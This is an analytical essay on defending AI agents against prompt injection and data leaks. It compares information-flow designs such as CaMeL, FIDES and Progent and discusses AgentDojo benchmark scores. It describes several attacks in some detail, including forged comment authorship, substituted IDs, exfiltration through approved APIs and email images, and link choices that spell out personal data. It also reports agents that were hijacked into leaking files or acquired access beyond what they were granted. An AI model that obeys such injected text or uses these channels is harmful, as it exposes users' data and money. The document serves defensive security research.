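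Software can infer some labels. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though they acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. They also suggest that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so the address could be trusted even when the text isn't. The system could then distinguish the accountant's messages from a stranger's, but not from those of an attacker who had taken over the accountant's account.

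In tests, SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled as unfiltered, before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted in real use. That would prevent the false alarms, but it would make the trusted label less reliable because almost anyone can edit Wikipedia.

Somebody must also write the security policies. CaMeL's developers list this as a limitation and worry that users will tire of approving exceptions. Willison otherwise welcomes the design but is nervous about anything that makes ordinary users think about security policies, which he finds hard himself.

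Ji and colleagues demonstrate an attack on an agent running CaMeL. A homeowner asks the agent to let his daughter into the house, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker adds text to the message that substitutes his own ID. The plan stays the same, but the agent gives the attacker access. They present this as a way around CaMeL, but it seems fairer to call it a missing policy, since a rule requiring the ID to come from a trusted source would have stopped the call. That rule would also block the homeowner's genuine request, because he told the agent to take the ID from the message.

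### When labels spread too far

Suppose Ruth's assistant reads forty emails from forty people and then drafts a reply to one of them. If each email is labelled as readable only by Ruth and its sender, Ruth is the only person who may read all forty. The draft inherits that restriction even if it just says "Thursday is fine", so the assistant can't send it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

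Hiding data in variables, as FIDES does, delays the problem by keeping most of the forty emails out of the conversation. A system can also use narrower labels. Costa and colleagues describe work by Siddiqui and others in which software finds the messages that influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The reply to one sender might then depend on only one email. This gives useful results, but the system has to estimate influence and run the model again.

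*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes labels that record how much information an output carries about each source, not just whether it carries any. It also suggests relaxing the labels on data when software can verify where the data came from, as with documentation signed by its publisher. A signature would confirm who published the documentation, but not that its instructions are safe for Ruth.

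FlowSeal, a system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), uses the labels to decide what to inspect. It tracks which private records may have influenced a message. Before the message leaves, a language model compares it with those records and looks for paraphrases or coded references. A strict label would block "Thursday is fine", but FlowSeal could recognise that the message reveals nothing from the other thirty-nine emails. However, the system again depends on the judgement of a model, which may miss a well-disguised leak.

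Labels can also permit more than the dual-model pattern does. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model that has read untrusted text keep using tools, as long as the labels permit each call. For example, an assistant that has read a stranger's email could still look up a public train timetable but couldn't send a contract.

### Plans written before anyone has seen the data

Like other designs that fix a plan in advance, CaMeL is a poor fit for a request such as "handle anything routine". According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one.

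This matters more often in some kinds of work than in others. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat work, by whether the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads. The calls did depend on it in about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but only 5% of office tasks. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as to pay a bill. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues count this as intended behavior, even though it leaves the user's bill unpaid.

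The problem grows when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has to allow for windows and messages it can't predict. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares the resulting plans with those for AgentDojo:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

In the computer-use plans, about 24 of the 40 branches depended on a model's answer. Having that many branches lets a plan handle more situations, but it also gives an attacker who can influence the answers more paths to choose from.

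Blind planning may also waste a capable model's abilities. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested a design called COBRA, in which GPT-5 writes the plan and a separate model operates the screen. When the second model was small, COBRA completed 8.6 percentage points more tasks than that model did working alone and reacting as it went. With a larger model, the gain was only 2.5 points, and COBRA did worse in the email program Thunderbird. GPT-5's help may account for much of the gain, so these figures probably understate what a strong model loses by planning blind.

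Nikolaou and colleagues address a related cost. CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the call, so a long task can fail at its last step. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of every path the program could take, and a model checker, a program that tests such diagrams exhaustively, looks for a path that breaks a rule. One rule for direct messages is

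AG(*send message* ⇒ *recipient trusted*),

where AG means "at every step of every path". A plan that takes the recipient's address from a stranger's email breaks this rule, so CaMeLoT can reject it before opening the email. It then shows the planner the offending path so that the planner can try again.

CaMeLoT leaves the check on permitted readers to CaMeL, because those readers may not be known until the program runs. CaMeLoT's analysis of loops is also conservative, so it may reject some safe plans.

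### Leaks through the program's branches

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Suppose the assistant's plan is to email a broker if Ruth's bank balance is above $10,000. The message may contain only a greeting, but the broker learns something about her balance from its arrival. Security researchers call this an implicit flow.

FIDES leaves such leaks open by design. It guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which stops secret data from being copied to someone who isn't allowed to read it. An observer who sees which tools the agent uses may still infer something about the secret. The stronger guarantee, noninterference, requires that changing the secret makes no difference to anything an outsider can see. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would in effect forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible after using a tool that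 might read a secret.

CaMeL has a strict mode that covers some implicit flows. In this mode, the interpreter adds a condition's labels to whatever happens inside the branch, so the email to the broker counts as depending on the balance. If the broker isn't allowed to know the balance, CaMeL blocks the email.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a gap in this protection. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if the balance is low. CaMeL adds the balance's label to the variable only when the program makes that change. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and the variable stays "yes" with a public label. A later line can then email the broker because the variable is "yes", and CaMeL will allow it.

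They also found a leak outside CaMeL's interpreter, in the loop that reruns failed programs. This loop carries no labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it, and enough attempts could reveal all of it.

A stranger who emails Ruth can't easily exploit the skipped branch, because he doesn't write the program and would need one that happened to have this structure. The copied contract is a much larger risk for Ruth. The gap matters more for CaMeL's claim to offer a guarantee, since its developers have no formal proof and say they need one.

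Garby and colleagues present LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every step of a program carries the labels forward. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including those in which a model writes code, and checked the proof by computer. An observer can still learn something from whether a program finishes. A programmer who wants to treat untrusted data as trusted has to write an explicit instruction, which a reviewer can find.

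An agent built in LLMbda completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Turning the checks on halved CaMeL's score. This is some evidence that noninterference is less restrictive than Costa and colleagues feared, though it covers only banking tasks.

### When one agent instructs another

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL. One gave instructions, one queried a database and one sent messages. They asked the agents to send a summary of a company's job applicants to Julie on Slack, and planted a hostile instruction in the database.

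The first two agents followed their plans. But the agent in charge pasted the summary, which included the hostile instruction, into its request to the third. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as if its user had written it, and added a line that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

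The researchers ran the agents without any policies on tool calls. A rule about recipients might not have helped, since the third agent would have treated the outsider's address as coming from its own user. They argue that, under mild assumptions, any such group of agents can fail this way if even one of its tools returns untrusted data.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for instructions that contain no untrusted data and a second for labeled values. The receiving planner reads only the instructions and refers to the values by name. Agents completed fewer tasks this way, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models. If Ruth's assistant hands work to another company's agent, both agents have to support the second channel, or her data arrives as plain text without labels.

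## How well do these designs perform in tests?

Most published scores for these designs come from a single test, AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates workplaces where an agent does ordinary jobs while some of the text it reads contains an attack.

### Inside AgentDojo

The four workplaces are a Slack workspace, a travel agency, an online bank, and an office suite with mail, a calendar and files. The services are simulated, but they record what the agent does, so a payment lowers the simulated balance. Each workplace has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker goals. At the bank, for example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while the attacker wants the agent to send him as much money as possible.

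AgentDojo pairs each user task with each attacker's goal in the same workplace. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 goals, which gives

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

attack cases for the office, Slack, travel and banking respectively. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, used a later version with 949 cases.

Each run contributes to one or more of these scores:

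- usefulness, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking
- usefulness under attack, the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker
- attack success rate, the share of attack cases in which the attacker reaches his goal

Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the mailbox, the bank balance and so on afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because an attack that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

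A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the agent resisted. In AgentDojo, one of the attacker's goals is to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o never managed both, but it often did one, which AgentDojo counts as a failed attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to help separate resistance from incompetence.

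The standard attack is one fixed message that tells the agent to do the attacker's task first. Small changes to the message can greatly affect how often it succeeds. Addressing GPT-4o as Claude cut the success rate from 45.8% to 23.7%, while choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised it by 10%. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at each new defence, but many papers still report results only for the standard message.

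The tasks are also short. None needs more than 18 tool calls, and the agent starts afresh after each task. Ruth's assistant might keep the same conversation going all morning, so an attacker could use an email to instruct it to wait until she gives it a job that requires the tools the attack needs. AgentDojo's first version had no delayed attacks of this kind.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the scoring. In some cases the attack overwrites information the agent needs, such as the amount on the bill, so no agent could complete the task. In others the agent fails if it sends two messages when the test expects exactly one, even if one of the two is right. Correcting these faults raised GPT-4o's score for usefulness under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

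### Scores and costs

The simplest least-privilege design that Debenedetti and colleagues tested is a tool filter. Before reading any data, the model chooses the tools the task needs, and the software withholds the rest. This cut attack success against GPT-4o to 7.5%, because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something. But in 17% of cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The contract email would be one of these cases, since handling routine mail requires permission to both read and send.

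Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose the Sanitizer, a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove anything that looks like an attack. It is one of the filters that rely on guesswork, and it is a useful baseline for judging the more elaborate designs.

| Design | Test and model | Tasks completed, without and with the design | Attack success, without and with | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
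| Tool filter | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 83.0%, 73.1% | 57.7%, 6.8% | A step to choose tools |
| Sanitizer | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 83.0%, 74.1% | 57.7%, 0% | 2.7 times the output tokens |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 83.0%, 53.6% | 57.7%, 0% | 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output |
| Progent | AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With it and under attack: 59.7% in banking, 88.5% in the office | With it: 0% | Policies written by hand |
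| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for tasks | 73.0%, 68.3% | 39.1%, 0% | About a third more tokens |

Only the first three rows of the table are close to a fair comparison. Even there, Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they compared its developers' published figures with their own run of the unprotected agent. CaMeL's 53.6% completion rate also has a margin of almost 10 points either way. Secondary accounts report a much smaller drop, from 84% of tasks completed without CaMeL to 77% with it. Different models could explain the discrepancy, so the 29-point drop in the table may overstate how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

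CaMeL compares better when somebody is attacking. The unprotected agent's usefulness fell from 83.0% to 50.0%, while CaMeL's stayed at about 54%.

CaMeL's scores also depend on extra documentation. Its planner needs the format of each tool's result in advance, which AgentDojo's tool descriptions omit. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to get reasonable scores, and they say CaMeL's original tests needed it too. They consider this a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools. It could be a bigger job for Ruth's assistant, because few tools on popular MCP servers declare the structure of their output.

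Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent's protection and its usefulness on different benchmarks. A system can reach 0% attack success by blocking almost everything, so SEAgent's row doesn't show that it is safe and useful on the same tasks. Ji and colleagues call the average loss modest on API-Bank, a collection of ordinary tool-use tasks, but for tasks that needed two tools, the share of correct calls fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. In another version of the same test the loss was only 8 points, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

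SEAgent used 32–39% fewer tokens than an unprotected system in longer tasks shared among several agents. However, Ji and colleagues had turned off policy enforcement for those tasks, and the saving came from a component that condenses the conversation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much overhead the security rules add.

FIDES and PFI are harder to compare with the other designs. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES has "a modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo compared with unprotected agents. This is an average, and the loss could be larger in banking, where more tasks depend on instructions in a file. PFI's scores come from what is in effect a different test, because Kim and colleagues changed AgentDojo's tools to work with access tokens, added trusted data sources and wrote PFI's trust policy by hand.

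Shi and colleagues originally tested Progent with GPT-4o both acting as the agent and writing the policies. They used AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the latter seriously flawed because it forces the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success without any defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%, so even a weak defence would look effective against the higher figure.

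### A rival's re-test

Nearly all these scores, like ScopeGate's, come from the people who built the designs. The table's figures for Progent are an exception. They come from *Bounded Agents* (2026), which presents a competing system and reports a re-run of Progent under the same conditions. Neither system let any attack succeed. Progent scored an average of 1.6 points higher on tasks completed under attack, but the testers had decided beforehand to treat a difference that small as a tie.

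The result is reassuring because it comes from a rival with little reason to favor Progent. But the testers wrote the policies by hand, so the test didn't measure how well a language model writes them. The files for Progent's half of the comparison are also not public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have resisted many of the attacks by itself, leaving few for either system to stop.

*Bounded Agents* avoids this last difficulty in a separate test of its own system. The testers insert the attacker's tool calls directly, as if he had already taken control, rather than relying on a hostile message to persuade the model. This leaves 609 usable cases instead of 949, because some of AgentDojo's attacks involve no harmful tool call. It is the more relevant test for a design that is meant to work without trusting the model.

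### Attackers who adapt

The Sanitizer had a perfect score on AgentDojo, but stronger attacks on the Slack tasks succeeded in 30% of cases. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked it in three stages, moving to the next stage only where the previous one had failed. AgentDojo's fixed messages never succeeded. Messages disguised as harmless background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model that was told about the defence and revised its attempts over ten rounds added the other 17.5 points. PromptArmor, a competing filter, let through 75.5%.

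*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The attackers knew which defence they faced and tuned their text against it, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. Against most of the twelve, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero.

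The twelve defences relied on prompt wording, extra training, detectors for hostile text or hidden checks on the model's behaviour, and none was architectural. The results therefore don't carry over to CaMeL or FIDES, where rewording an email can't remove the label from an address. They also don't show that those designs are secure. The zeros in the table mostly come from tests with fixed messages that weren't written to exploit each design's weaknesses. An attacker who knew he faced CaMeL would look for a missing policy or a harmful value that the policy accepts. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing that makes the model recommend that hotel every time. Isolating the model that reads the listing doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only wants to change the answer.

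Attacks also succeed more often when the user's request leaves more for the agent to decide, as "Handle anything routine" does. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks and sorts the tasks by how fully the user has specified them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the generated attacks succeeded in 66.7% of banking cases where the user left the choice of action to the agent. The rate was 23.2% when the request was partly specified and 13.9% when it was fully specified.

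### A dual-model test with summaries

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested a looser form of the dual-model pattern, in which the privileged model reads a free-text summary of each tool result instead of only a variable name.

In the main test, several GPT-5.4 agents fixed different bugs in the same code repository. With no attack present, the summaries reduced the share of bugs fixed by 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0), from a baseline of 55.5%. Hagag and colleagues attribute the drop to details that the summaries left out. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, which passed on only restricted values, lost 23 points. The two tests used different tasks and models, but free text plausibly preserves more of what a programmer needs.

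ORBIT is much less informative about protection, because none of its reported experiments with this defence used prompt injection. In one, the researchers gave an agent secret orders to plant a security flaw. The summaries cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 48%, while a small model that judged each action separately cut it to 12%. This test is poorly suited to a quarantine, because the hostile orders were in the agent's own instructions and never passed through it. The attacks also didn't adapt to the defences, which Hagag and colleagues say probably makes the defences look better than they are.

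The model that judged the agents' actions blocked at least one by mistake in 28% of harmless tasks, yet the agents tried another way and fixed about as many bugs as before. A broker's mistakes may therefore do little harm in programming, where there is often another way to do the job, but they do more harm when the blocked call is the job itself, such as paying a particular person.

### Would a better model be enough?

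In 2024 more capable models were, if anything, easier to hijack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker ones often fell for an attack but failed to carry it out. Current models do far better against the same attacks. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the developer of an authorization gateway tried AgentDojo's standard attack message on two 2026 models, with 20 banking cases for each. No attack succeeded even without a defence, so the gateway could not lower the success rate. It did reduce the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 100% to 80%, because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee.

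One reason for Ruth to use a broker despite these figures is that the models still made mistakes. In the attacked runs, the gateway stopped seven calls that served the attacker, so an attack success rate of zero does not mean that the models never made such calls.

The sample is also small. If the true success rate were 14%, an attacker would fail in all 20 independent cases about 5% of the time. The standard message has also been public since 2024. *AutoDojo* reports that it succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model, with no defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced this to zero but also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. Newly generated attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases despite the filter.

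A stranger can also write to Ruth as often as he likes, and the arithmetic is the same as for a filter that misses some attacks. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
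| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Willison calls blocking 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security because attackers can keep trying. To keep the chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds below 1%, a model would have to resist all but about one in 100,000 attempts. AgentDojo is far too small to measure a rate that low. A model that resisted all 949 of its attacks could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, and at that rate the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 95%.

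Real attempts are not independent. A model that ignores one email will probably ignore a close copy of it, so sending the same text 1,000 times helps the attacker less than the formula implies. But the attacker can also vary the text or target thousands of companies that use the same model, and robbing any one of them may be enough.

If a broker sends mail only to Ruth's accountant and her clients, *p* is zero for mailing the contract to a stranger's address, and repeated attempts don't raise it. This assumes that the broker has no bugs, the list has no wrong entries and there is no route around the broker. On present evidence, better models can't provide that kind of assurance. They do reduce the number of bad calls that reach the broker, and they may matter most for harmful calls that the rules allow.

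## What can still go wrong when every call is permitted?

Even if nothing can get around Ruth's broker, its code has no bugs, and it applies her policy correctly to every call, the calls it allows can still harm her. Her policy may rely on information that an attacker has forged, or it may leave out something that matters, such as who owns the account at the other end. Some of these failures can happen without an attacker.

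### Forged facts

Ruth asks her assistant to apply the fix that a colleague recommended in a bug report on the company's public repository. Her policy allows small changes to the code, and she has told the assistant to ignore advice from strangers. A stranger posts a comment that the assistant misreads as two, the second apparently from the colleague. The assistant then applies a fix as Ruth asked, but uses the stranger's code.

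Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) named this kind of attack agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The software that fetches a comment gives the model the author's name and the text together, separated by punctuation. An ordinary program reads that punctuation by strict rules, but a language model only estimates where one field ends and the next begins, so it can mistake part of a comment for a new record with its own author. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, which makes it hard to block by removing a few special characters.

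Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary prompt injection in symbols. Let *M* be the model's output, *I* the instructions, *T* the trusted data (such as authors' names), *U* the untrusted data (such as the text of comments) and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. An ordinary injection succeeds if

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*),

so that the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction. Agent data injection succeeds if

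*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*),

so that the model treats the attacker's text as a fact supplied by trusted software. The agent keeps working on the user's task, and a defence that looks for smuggled orders finds none. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a design for long-running agents, notes that an attacker may not need to give any instruction. The agent can follow the user's intended steps exactly and still send a payment to an account number that the attacker chose.

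Choi and colleagues demonstrated their attack on six products. A planted product review led three browser agents (Nanobrowser, Anthropic's Claude extension and Google's Antigravity) to click a button of the attacker's choice, such as "Buy Now", when the user had only asked for a summary of the reviews. Three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) ran a command that seemed to come from a project's maintainer. The same three accepted a malicious code change because its description contained a forged record of a check they had never run.

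The researchers then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and tried them on an agent running GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. With no added defence, ordinary injections succeeded in 0.2% of 935 cases and agent data injection in 49.1% of its cases. The defences did much less against forged facts than they do against orders:

| Defence | Success rate of agent data injection |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
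| Filter on incoming text | 50.0% |
| Model that compares each action with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed in advance | 40.7% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies, as a dual-model design | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% |

The filter on incoming text flagged none of the 108 attacks. CaMeL's normal mode did badly because a bug dropped the labels that mark data as untrusted when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result. Its strict mode kept the labels. Because software sets them, a comment can stay marked as untrusted even when the model believes that a colleague wrote it. But the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks in strict mode, compared with 86.5% with no added defence.

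Random tags interfered with the agent's work much less, and it still completed 83.3% of its tasks. The software adds an unpredictable string to the name of each genuine field, so an attacker has to guess the string to imitate a field. The tags mostly failed when the agent processed a whole list, for example when it included a forged transaction in a total.

These rates come from one model and attacks the researchers wrote, and they assume the attacker knows how the agent formats its data. Choi told The Hacker News that the team had recovered that format even from cloud services that hide it. He also said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, but that as of July 2026 he knew of no fix, released or planned. Nobody has publicly reported a real attack of this kind.

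For Ruth's bug report, ordinary software could check the recorded author of each comment and pass only the colleague's comments to the model, so the stranger's text would never reach it. GitHub's integrity filtering works on this principle. Such filtering is less useful when the assistant has to read messages from people Ruth doesn't know.

### Why an approval prompt may not reveal the forgery

People stop reading approval prompts when they see too many, but even an attentive user can miss a forged fact. The Claude extension asked for permission before it clicked, but according to Choi and colleagues, its prompt contained only a request to click an element, without identifying the element or giving a reason.

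The coding agents made matters worse by displaying their reasoning alongside the command, because the reasoning repeated the forged claim that a maintainer had recommended that command. The defence that compares each action with the user's request had a similar problem. It referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a human reviewer, but identified the real cause in only one.

If software filled in the author's name from GitHub's records, Ruth would see that the advice came from someone she didn't know. If the attacker had forged the result of a check, Ruth would need the software's own log of which checks ran.

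### Approved services that carry data out

A list of approved destinations usually names sites, but anyone may have an account on an approved site. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran its code in a virtual machine that could reach very few sites, one of which was Anthropic's developer API. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a January 2026 demonstration in which a hostile document led the agent to upload a user's confidential loan papers through that API to the attacker's account. The agent did not have to ask for approval.

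PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* calls Haiku Anthropic's weakest model, but adds that a similar attack worked on Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable. The agent misused its permission to read the user's files and contact an approved service, and nothing checked whose account on that service would receive the files. A broker that holds the credentials could remove any key it didn't supply and attach the user's own, so that the files would go to the user's account.

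An email that an agent sends only to its own user can still leak data, even though it satisfies the rule that every recipient must be a permitted reader. Willison reported in May 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened the message, the mail program loaded images from outside sites, and the requests for those images could carry links for downloading the user's OneDrive files. To prevent this, the broker would have to remove outside images from anything the agent writes, or the mail program would have to refuse to load them.

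Lists of approved domains also go wrong over time. In September 2025, researchers found that Salesforce's Agentforce still accepted images from a domain that had expired. They registered the domain and received customer data through it. The default list for Antigravity's browser included a site built to record the requests it receives. Willison calls it "a tricky proposition" to find domains that can't be used to carry data out.

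An honest service can also receive more than it needs. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested whether agents copy personal details, such as a user's income bracket, into calls to services that should not receive them. Stronger privacy instructions reduced disclosure from 66.7% to 26.7%. Under the strongest instructions, two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, while three Claude models disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions. These samples are too small to rank the models, but they suggest that instructions alone are unreliable. A broker could block these disclosures if someone specified which fields each service may receive. *ToolMinimize* (2026) proposes rewriting each call to expose less personal data.

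### Harmless calls that reveal a secret together

Suppose a company lets its staff see salary totals but not individual salaries. An employee queries the total for all ten employees, which is $520,000, and then the total for nine of them, which is $460,000. Both queries comply with the policy, but together they reveal that the tenth employee earns $60,000. Database researchers have studied this problem for decades.

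A hijacked agent can also split a secret across many small requests. Anthropic had limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that came from the user, a search, or a page already fetched, so that Claude couldn't make up an address and hide data in it. In July 2026, Willison described an attack that used links on fetched pages. The attacker's site offered a series of links, and the ones Claude chose spelled out personal details letter by letter. At that rate, a ten-letter name would take ten requests, all of them permitted. If a page offers *k* links, each choice can carry up to log₂ *k* bits, or about 4.7 bits for an alphabet of 26.

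The researcher, Ayush Paul, obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw, and it stopped the tool from following links inside fetched pages. This closes the channel, but it also prevents Claude from using the tool to follow ordinary links.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies privacy leaks that occur without an attacker. An agent carries out a harmless request with ordinary tools. No single result reveals a particular secret about the user, but together the results let the agent infer something private that the task didn't require. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to write handover notes for a colleague who is allowed to see both her calendar and her expenses. Her calendar has an afternoon blocked out every second Thursday, and her expenses show parking near a cancer clinic on the same days. If the assistant combines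 these records to explain her absences, it tells the colleague something that neither record states.

The labels that track permitted readers don't prevent this. The colleague is allowed to read both the calendar and the expenses, so the labels also allow the colleague to read anything that combines them.

The companies that run the tools can also infer facts about users from the calls. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) collected 67,950 records of calls to tools on 25 MCP servers and found that they can reveal more about users than the users disclosed. Using facts already inferred from the calls to infer the remaining ones brought a small reported gain, with accuracy 3.3 percentage points higher than an estimate that ignored the calls.

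Surapani and colleagues consider limits on aggregation the least satisfied of their seven requirements for authorizing agents. They rated ten families of mechanisms, including OAuth, capabilities and sandboxes, against each requirement. Each of the other six requirements had at least one family that covered it substantially. Two families, information-flow control and signed records of where data came from, partially covered limits on aggregation, and the other eight didn't cover them at all.

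A broker that decides on each call separately cannot detect what the calls reveal together. Labels add some history, but they record which sources contributed to an answer, not what someone could infer from it. Database techniques, such as auditing queries or adding noise to answers, assume that the data is fixed and the questions are statistical, but an agent draws on mail, calendars and files that keep changing, and combines them by reasoning in ordinary language.

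A rule against all combination would also make an assistant useless, because people use it to connect information from different places. The limit would have to depend on the task, and Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that calculates how much a given task may reveal. Two of them assigned the ratings from the sources they reviewed, so a solution may exist outside those sources. The partial measures they list include a query budget and human approval for sensitive conclusions. For Ruth, it may be simpler to give the assistant only the calendar when it writes handover notes.

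### Authority acquired during a task

A permitted call can have results that the policy doesn't cover. Suppose Ruth lets her assistant spend $20 on a server for testing code. The order, price and supplier all match her policy, but the supplier gives the server a default identity that can read all of her company's stored data. The assistant now has access that nobody decided to give it, and programs on the server might use that access without going through her broker.

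Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that buying or creating a resource and being allowed to use it should be separate decisions. Their broker handles a new resource in six steps:

1. The agent proposes to acquire the resource.
2. The broker reserves whatever the purchase will consume, such as money.
3. It sends the request to the supplier.
4. It puts what comes back in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
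5. Software reads the supplier's records to find out what the resource can actually do.
6. The broker decides whether to activate it, given everything else the task already controls.

If the broker activates the resource, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker, never the underlying credential.

A spending limit can't replace the sixth step. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that registers for four free workers under different names when its policy allows only one. A spending limit doesn't stop this because the workers are free. In another example, the supplier refunds a purchase but the credential still works, so the agent gets its money back and keeps its access. Their broker therefore counts active resources separately from money. It also combines permissions that come from the same source so that the agent can't reset a limit by opening a new account.

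In the researchers' tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. When they connected the design to Docker, software that runs containers, none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized start. They prepared all these cases themselves, so the results mainly show that the rules work as written.

The fifth step may be the hardest in practice. The broker can assess a resource only if the supplier reports everything the resource can do, and it must refuse to activate the resource if that information is missing. Zhu and Wang examined 32 items from five outside sources, and none contained all the necessary information. Some suppliers already provide part of the control. For example, Amazon's cloud service requires one permission to launch a server and another to attach a particular identity to it.

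An agent can also expand its own abilities by installing a package or adding a tool server. Surapani and colleagues suggest binding the agent's credentials to its exact set of tools, so that any change to the tools invalidates the credentials until somebody approves the new set.

### One identity for many users

A company's shared assistant may connect to the personnel database under its own service account. If an employee without access to salaries asks the assistant for them, the database receives a valid request from an account that is allowed to read them, and has no way to identify the employee. A broker that receives only the assistant's identity can't identify the employee either, even if it applies its policy correctly.

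Surapani and colleagues found this arrangement in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform for building agents. Each agent runs under a service role, so the platform can trace every call to that role, but the permissions do not identify the person who gave the task. They say Google's and Microsoft's platforms follow the same pattern. They also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. They treat such surveys as only indicative, because the organizations behind them may have a commercial interest.

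The control is to send the user's identity along with the agent's, for example by token exchange, and to require that both have permission to read the data. If the database can't check both identities, the broker has to do so before using the shared account. The broker should also log the user's name, because otherwise an investigator will be able to see only that the assistant made the request.

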